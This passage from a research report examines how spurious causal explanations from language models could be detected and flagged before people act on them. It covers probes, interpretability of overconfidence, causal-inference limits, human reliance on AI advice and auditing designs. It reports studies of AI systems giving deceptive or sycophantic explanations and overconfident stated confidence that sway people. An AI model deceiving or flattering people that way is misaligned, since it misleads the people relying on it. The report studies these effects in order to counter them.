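| Probe, difference between activations with and without the image | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |

The probes in the middle row are the most relevant, because they use only what happens when the model sees the image. They did better than the text classifier by 7 to 13 percentage points, so the activations contain some information that the wording lacks. But their accuracy of 61% to 75% is too low to rely on for a single answer. The researchers also dropped a third model because it gave too few answers that were not mirage-like.

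The result in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label comes from comparing the answers with and without the image, and this probe uses the activations from the same two runs. A model that writes "I can't see an image" in one run and describes a fracture in the other will have different activations. Anyone who can run the model without the image can compare the answers directly.

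All these figures also depend on the label, which is only a proxy for whether the model used the image. A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used it when it was available. The probes therefore detect answers that probably would have been the same without the image.

The researchers suspect that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the text of the question is enough to suggest an answer. In the other, the model behaves as if it had formed a false image. To tell them apart, they measured how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer, a*, compared with an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

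PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | empty prompt)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on a broad set of university-level questions and −0.41 on the radiology questions, where the text didn't help. The probes also worked best on radiology, which fits the idea that mirages there are of the second kind. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not test it by changing the activations.

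None of the questions was selected to test causal explanations. A probe trained on questions such as "Is there a fracture?" might not detect that a model explained an umbrella by rain without using the sky in the picture. A model can also use the picture and still explain it wrongly, for example by describing a tilted shelf correctly and then treating it as evidence of an earthquake.

### Components that raise stated confidence

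If a model's stated confidence is often too high, one can ask which parts of the model produce the number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied this in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. For wrong answers, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the correct one, changed nothing else, and recorded how the confidence changed. They measured the model's leaning towards high confidence as:

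average logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of six low numbers (0 to 30)

In some cases this leaning fell sharply when the correct answer replaced the wrong one, so the model was more confident in its own error than in the truth. Zhao and colleagues traced the signal in these cases mainly to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. These included attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process each word separately. In Qwen, 8 of the 10 most important components for one set of questions were also among the top 10 for the other two sets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the measured leaning in the two models.

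The researchers then steered the models away from overconfidence. They computed the average difference, v, between a component's activations after the wrong answer and after the correct one, and subtracted part of it:

h′ = h − αv

On questions about little-known facts, this reduced calibration error (the usual version, which doesn't square the gaps) from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The error fell less on multiple-choice exam questions, by at most 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. On two sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results to the smaller models.

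These large gains in calibration don't show that the models' stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states a confidence of 20% has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After another intervention, which gave the key components the same average activations for every question, Llama had a calibration error of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Those scores are compatible with a model that simply states a low confidence every time.

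The tracing results are more informative about whether stated confidence can serve as a warning. Zhao and colleagues found that the components behind stated confidence responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct, and overlapped only partly with the components that retrieve facts. If the same is true of causal claims, a high confidence score mostly reflects a tendency to sound confident. This is a guess, because the study tested only factual questions.

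Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for the source of overconfidence in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and medicine, and measured confidence by the probability of the chosen answer instead of a number stated by the model. They sorted the answers into four classes, by whether they were right or wrong and whether confidence was high or low. For each class, they estimated which attention heads supported the model's answers. Their method, CoCHI, switches off six to eight heads, chosen from those that support confident errors and those that don't support confident correct answers.

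CoCHI's gains over simpler methods were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, rescaling the logits gave a calibration error of 0.057 and CoCHI gave 0.049, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 60.1% and 61.2%. Switching off only the heads that supported confident errors lowered accuracy to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and made calibration much worse. Switching off a random set of heads of matching size was nearly as damaging, so the intervention may have removed too much. Ren and colleagues did not find a group of heads that produces only confident errors.

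Both methods depend on questions with known answers, so they are very hard to use on causal explanations. To compute v, researchers have to replace a model's wrong answer with the correct one, and for most past events nobody knows the correct cause for certain. Faults introduced deliberately into cloud software would be a good place to start, because their causes are known.

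## Whether errors can be flagged before anyone acts on them

A warning about a spurious explanation is most useful before anyone acts on it. If the council closes the ice-cream kiosk to reduce rescues, the owner loses a summer's income, even if everyone later learns that hot weather explains the rescues. Early warnings work only if a checker can tell spurious explanations from sound ones, can do so before the outcome is known, and can change what people do by warning them. All three conditions hold for some errors. An invented citation, for example, is easy to detect immediately, and most readers would probably stop relying on a paper that doesn't exist. But each condition also fails in important cases.

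### The same data and opposite advice

A false explanation can fit all the evidence a checker has. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

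In the hospital's records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Someone who sees only these figures might draw a graph with a single arrow from drug to survival and recommend the drug for everyone. In the true graph, resistance affects both survival and, through blood pressure, who gets the drug. The results of treating everyone or no one would be:

P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

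P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

Both graphs fit the records of who took the drug and who survived, but they lead to opposite advice. More patients survive under the doctors' practice (44%) than under either policy, because the drug goes mostly to those it helps. More records of the same kind would not show which graph is right, but blood pressure readings would, though only if the checker also knew that doctors had used them to decide who got the drug.

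Data can also hide a real effect. A second example by Bareinboim and colleagues amounts to 100 patients in four groups of 25:

| Group | Took the treatment | Recovered | Would have recovered with the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered, so ΔP, the difference between the two recovery rates, is zero, as it would be for a useless treatment. Treating everyone would still raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the untreated patients who did not recover would have recovered with treatment. A checker that dismissed the treatment because ΔP is zero would be wrong.

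Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such ambiguity is general. They describe a system by one equation for each variable and a probability distribution over outside influences. For every such system, another produces the same observations but differs in the effect of at least one intervention. For instance, if the variables are correlated, the other system can have one hidden factor that drives them all, so the correlations remain but no variable affects another.

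Their causal hierarchy theorem extends the point to counterfactuals. If a system is picked at random from any smooth probability distribution, there is zero probability that a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy settles everything at a higher level. A few systems are exceptions. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, experiments settle every counterfactual question. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, add that no amount of data, even from unlimited ideal experiments, can verify an assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from observations and experiments. Knowing the order in which the variables occur doesn't change this.

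These results don't make causal inference impossible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. They concern what data can establish without further assumptions, and people often have good reasons for their assumptions, such as the belief that kiosks don't heat the air. The theorem also leaves room for data to narrow the possibilities. In the drug example, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, and 7.5% took it and died. The other 71% didn't take it, so the records don't show what it would have done to them. If everyone took it, survival would be somewhere between 21.5% and 92.5%. By the same reasoning, if no one took it, survival would be between 22.7% and 51.7%. The effect of the drug therefore lies between these limits:

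lowest: 21.5 − 51.7 = −30.2 percentage points

highest: 92.5 − 22.7 = +69.8 percentage points

With two options and two outcomes, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. A checker that made no assumptions would have to flag every causal claim based on such a table, including the true ones. Its warnings would be accurate, but they wouldn't help anyone tell true claims from false ones. It would be more useful for the checker to state the assumption the claim depends on, which here is that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who survives. The table doesn't show whether that is true, but a doctor at the hospital might know.

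Trying something slightly new doesn't always show which explanation is right either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same history and measures how far conditions must move from past ones before the models' predictions differ. For example, two theories about the kiosk might make the same prediction about opening it an hour later but opposite predictions about closing it.

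### Explanations that affect the outcome

When the available data can't settle a claim, one can wait and see whether its predictions come true. This doesn't help if people have to act first, and the outcome can be misleading if it depends on what people believe. In the placebo effect, a patient's belief that a medicine works helps to make it work. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019), in *Causality and deceit*, ask whether such self-confirming explanations are always possible. They assume three axioms:

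1. Every causal model describes exactly one process, so it is clear what the model predicts, even if the prediction is a probability.
2. Every process has at least one model whose predictions are indistinguishable, by the available observations, from what the process does.
3. A model stays valid when a fixed rule selects its settings. For example, someone with a model of how each school affects grades, and a list of where each teacher works, also has a model of grades by teacher.

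Let pred(M, a) be what model M predicts in circumstances a, and let q(M, a) be what happens in those circumstances when people believe M. A self-confirming model is one for which the two are indistinguishable. Pavlovic and Pavlovic construct it in four steps:

1. Some models have a blank for what people believe, and the belief is itself a model. Let S(M, N) be model M with its blank filled by model N. The axioms guarantee that S exists, and that pred(S(M, N), a) ≈ pred(M, N, a).
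2. Fill the blank in M with M itself, which gives S(M, M).
3. Consider what happens when people believe S(M, M). This is a process that depends on M, so by the second axiom it has a model. Call that model G, so that pred(G, M, a) ≈ q(S(M, M), a).
4. Fill the blank in G with G, and call the result Γ = S(G, G).

The predictions of Γ then match what happens when people believe Γ:

pred(Γ, a) ≈ pred(G, G, a) ≈ q(S(G, G), a) = q(Γ, a)

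Logicians use a similar construction to write sentences that refer to themselves.

A belief can also make itself false. Pavlovic and Pavlovic give the example of a restaurant that is empty on Fridays because customers believe it is too busy and stay away. When word gets around, they return and it is full again. The proof still applies. Suppose the restaurant has 100 regular customers, and the number who come is 100 minus the number they expect. If they expect 80, 20 come, but if they expect 50, 50 come, so that expectation is self-confirming. If the only possible beliefs were "full" and "empty", and the opposite always happened, neither belief could be self-confirming. A self-confirming model would then have to give probabilities or never produce a prediction, and the framework allows both.

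Pavlovic and Pavlovic conclude that all causal thinking, human or artificial, is "inexorably subjective" wherever models are among the causes of what they describe. Their proof supports a weaker claim, that a self-confirming model exists for each process that depends on belief. It doesn't show that people will come to hold that model, or that other false models are safe from refutation. The second axiom is also demanding, since it requires a language rich enough to model every process, including those that involve beliefs about models. And many explanations concern events whose causes belief can't change, such as last Saturday's rescue, although belief may alter what witnesses remember.

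A self-confirming explanation may also be partly right. The prediction "You will feel better if you take this pill" can be true because the patient believes it, but the explanation "The active ingredient will make you feel better" is spurious if only the belief matters. Counting recoveries can't separate the two claims. A trial can if half of the patients unknowingly receive a dummy pill, because both groups then believe the same thing. A checker should treat later success as confirmation of such an explanation only if it comes from a comparison in which belief was the same in both groups.

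### A second judge with other evidence

Research on perceived causality suggests one way to organise checks on a model's causal explanations. People who watch Michotte's launching effect still see one object push another when they know that no push occurred, and they avoid a false belief only because they learned this from outside the display. If a model's first explanation persists in the same way, asking the model to look again will not help, and someone with other evidence should judge the explanation.

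The comparison is weak in one respect. In people, the impression and the judgement respond to different evidence, so one can correct the other. Nobody has shown a similar division in language models, which use the same network for their first answer and their reconsidered one. Models also often change their answers when asked to reconsider, as those in Okumura's study did, whereas the impression of a push usually survives such a request. In this respect, an incautious answer is more like a hasty judgement than an illusion. But the practical advice doesn't depend on the comparison, because a second judge with only the same table faces the same ambiguity as the first, whether that judge is a person or a model.

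### How people respond to wrong explanations

A correct warning doesn't help if people ignore it, and automated advice can be hard to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.

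*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. The researchers gave high-school graduates difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly, and most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each group had about 25 people, who judged eight answers each.

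| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The table only partly supports this. An argument for the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right ones by nearly 14. Showing both sides had the best result for wrong answers, but it differed from no explanation by only about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 14, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. That result is promising but needs a larger test.

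The participants' ratings were a poor guide to faithfulness. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They rated only 56.5% of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering as helpful.

Other experiments had better results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test:

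| Support | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

One possible reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything needed to check an explanation of its answer. Someone who reads that a conclusion follows from the second rule can look at that rule. Most of Palod's participants lacked the knowledge to check the physics. Readers of a causal explanation are often in a similar position, because the evidence that would refute it, such as the weather record, isn't included with it.

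Diagnosis is closer to this report's subject, since a diagnosis explains a patient's symptoms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI support. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

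Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice don't support their view that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%), so some of the format's benefit may come from better advice. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

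The ranked list did worst. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. This may be because the list gave reasons for each disease, in order of likelihood, but no argument against the first. Palod's two-sided explanations did include such an argument. If this difference explains the result, an explanation should include the best evidence against its own conclusion, not just alternatives. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

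Explanations can also affect behaviour without improving decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI's predictions when given explanations but were no more accurate on average, and that persuasive explanations made them slower. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested 1,192 people and found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People found deceptive explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons, but this offers little protection against a false but coherent explanation like the kiosk one.

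### What warnings change

A general warning seems to have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A second version added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

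The two longer warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. But they didn't significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how it influences them.

The longest warning reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.09, though only the first reduction was significant. For both of the longer warnings, the data are compatible with a reduction in this belief of about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The study shows that any benefit is small, but not that there is none, and it didn't test a warning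 about a specific claim.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested more specific signals, including coloured highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, as well as a permanent disclaimer and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 400 participants solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images, and each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings. But the methods generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires accepting good advice. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice or wrongly rejecting it. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that highlighting and indirect answers often slowed people down.

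*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites more favourable evidence on stated uncertainty, from studies in which it helped people notice unreliable advice, made them think more carefully, or reduced their reliance on wrong answers. In the LSAT experiment, people recovered from 35.0% of wrong answers when shown probabilities, up from 27.5%, but they also followed fewer right answers, and overall accuracy barely changed. Stated confidence that doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones can only make people more cautious about all of them.

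Warnings may work better when they give specific reasons for doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check, and a warning about the kiosk could do the same by adding that the table doesn't record the weather.

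### How many warnings would be mistaken

People's reaction to warnings will also depend on how often the warnings are right. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are spurious. It catches 80% of the spurious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

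Of the 170 flags, 90 are mistaken, so a flagged explanation is slightly more likely to be sound than spurious. The checker also misses 20 spurious explanations. It is still useful, because 47% of the explanations it flags are spurious, compared with only 2.4% of the rest. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate an explanation, but not enough to reject it.

The same checker would perform very differently with other material:

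| Spurious explanations per 1,000 | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct | Spurious share of the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

When errors are rare, most warnings are false alarms, and readers may learn to ignore them. Most warnings are right if errors are common, but an explanation without a warning is still risky. An organisation has to estimate how often its models' explanations are spurious before it can know how much to trust a warning. It could do this by investigating a random sample of explanations, including some that the checker passed.

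Whether every flag is worth investigating depends on the costs. Suppose that investigating one explanation costs c, acting on a spurious one costs L, and an investigation always finds the truth. With 100 spurious explanations per 1,000, investigating all 170 flags costs 170c and prevents losses of 80L, so it is worthwhile if L is more than about 2.1 times c. L would easily be that high for decisions about medical treatment or mass redundancies, but it might not be for choosing which server to restart first.

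A second checker could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, the two would agree in flagging 64 of the 100 spurious explanations and only 9 of the 900 sound ones. About 88% of these joint flags would be correct, but requiring both checkers to agree would miss 36 spurious explanations. If the two checkers learned from similar text, their mistakes will tend to coincide and the improvement will be smaller.

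The figures also assume that people heed the warnings. If they ignored half the warnings at random, they would act on 60 of the 100 spurious explanations: the 20 that the checker missed and 40 of the 80 it caught.

### Three ways to check before acting

| Arrangement | Cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A separate auditor | Little for a second model, hours for an expert | The auditor shares the first model's mistakes or objects to everything |
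| A statement of what intervention would refute the claim | A few sentences | Nobody runs the test, or no one could |
| A small, reversible trial | Days to years, and control over the cause | Too few cases, effects that appear late, or results that depend on belief |

Okumura recommends a separate auditor, which, unlike a model helping a manager argue for a plan, isn't trying to justify it. A separate auditor matters more when AI agents also carry out the advice, because a false causal assumption can then affect execution, evaluation and the next plan before anyone reads it. To prevent this, the auditor would need the power to stop the process as well as comment on it.

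An auditor that receives only the first model's argument is in much the same position as Palod's participants. It would probably do better with the original data, the claim without the argument, so that persuasive wording can't sway it, and records that the first model didn't have. For the kiosk, the most useful addition would be a weather record. An organisation should also test its auditor on some well-supported claims to check that it doesn't block those too.

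It takes very little effort to state what would refute a causal claim. The kiosk claim, for example, would be wrong if a coin toss decided when the kiosk opened and rescues were no more common on open days. A consulting firm that credits AI with faster reports could predict that teams with early access will speed up more than teams that have to wait. If nobody can write such a statement, the claim is either too vague to act on or about a single, unrepeatable past event. Writing the statement beforehand also makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result as support.

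Stating a test for a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a model can write an excellent test for a false explanation. The kiosk claim, for example, is false but has a clear test. The test becomes useful when someone runs it, or when a reader notices that an existing record already contains the answer.

A small trial provides new evidence, so it can settle questions that the other two arrangements can only raise. The effort it takes depends mainly on how quickly results arrive. An engineer who blames a configuration change can reverse it on a few servers and may see within minutes whether the errors stop. The council has to wait much longer. If it tosses a coin each morning for 30 days to decide whether the kiosk opens, and the kiosk opens on half of them, the margin of error for the difference in rescues is about 33 percentage points, too wide to rule out the apparent 24-point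 effect in the raw table. Over a 90-day summer, the margin falls to about 19 points, which is narrow enough. After an inconclusive month, the council could easily take "no significant difference" to mean that the kiosk is safe.

Trials need extra care when people's expectations can affect the result. Teams given a new AI tool may work faster just because they expect it to save time. Giving the other teams a different new tool would make expectations more equal, though not identical. Other actions can't be tried on a small scale and then reversed. A company can't dismiss a tenth of its staff for a month to test whether AI can replace them, and a surgeon can't undo the removal of an organ. In such cases, evidence has to come beforehand from an auditor, from records, or from others who have already made the same choice.
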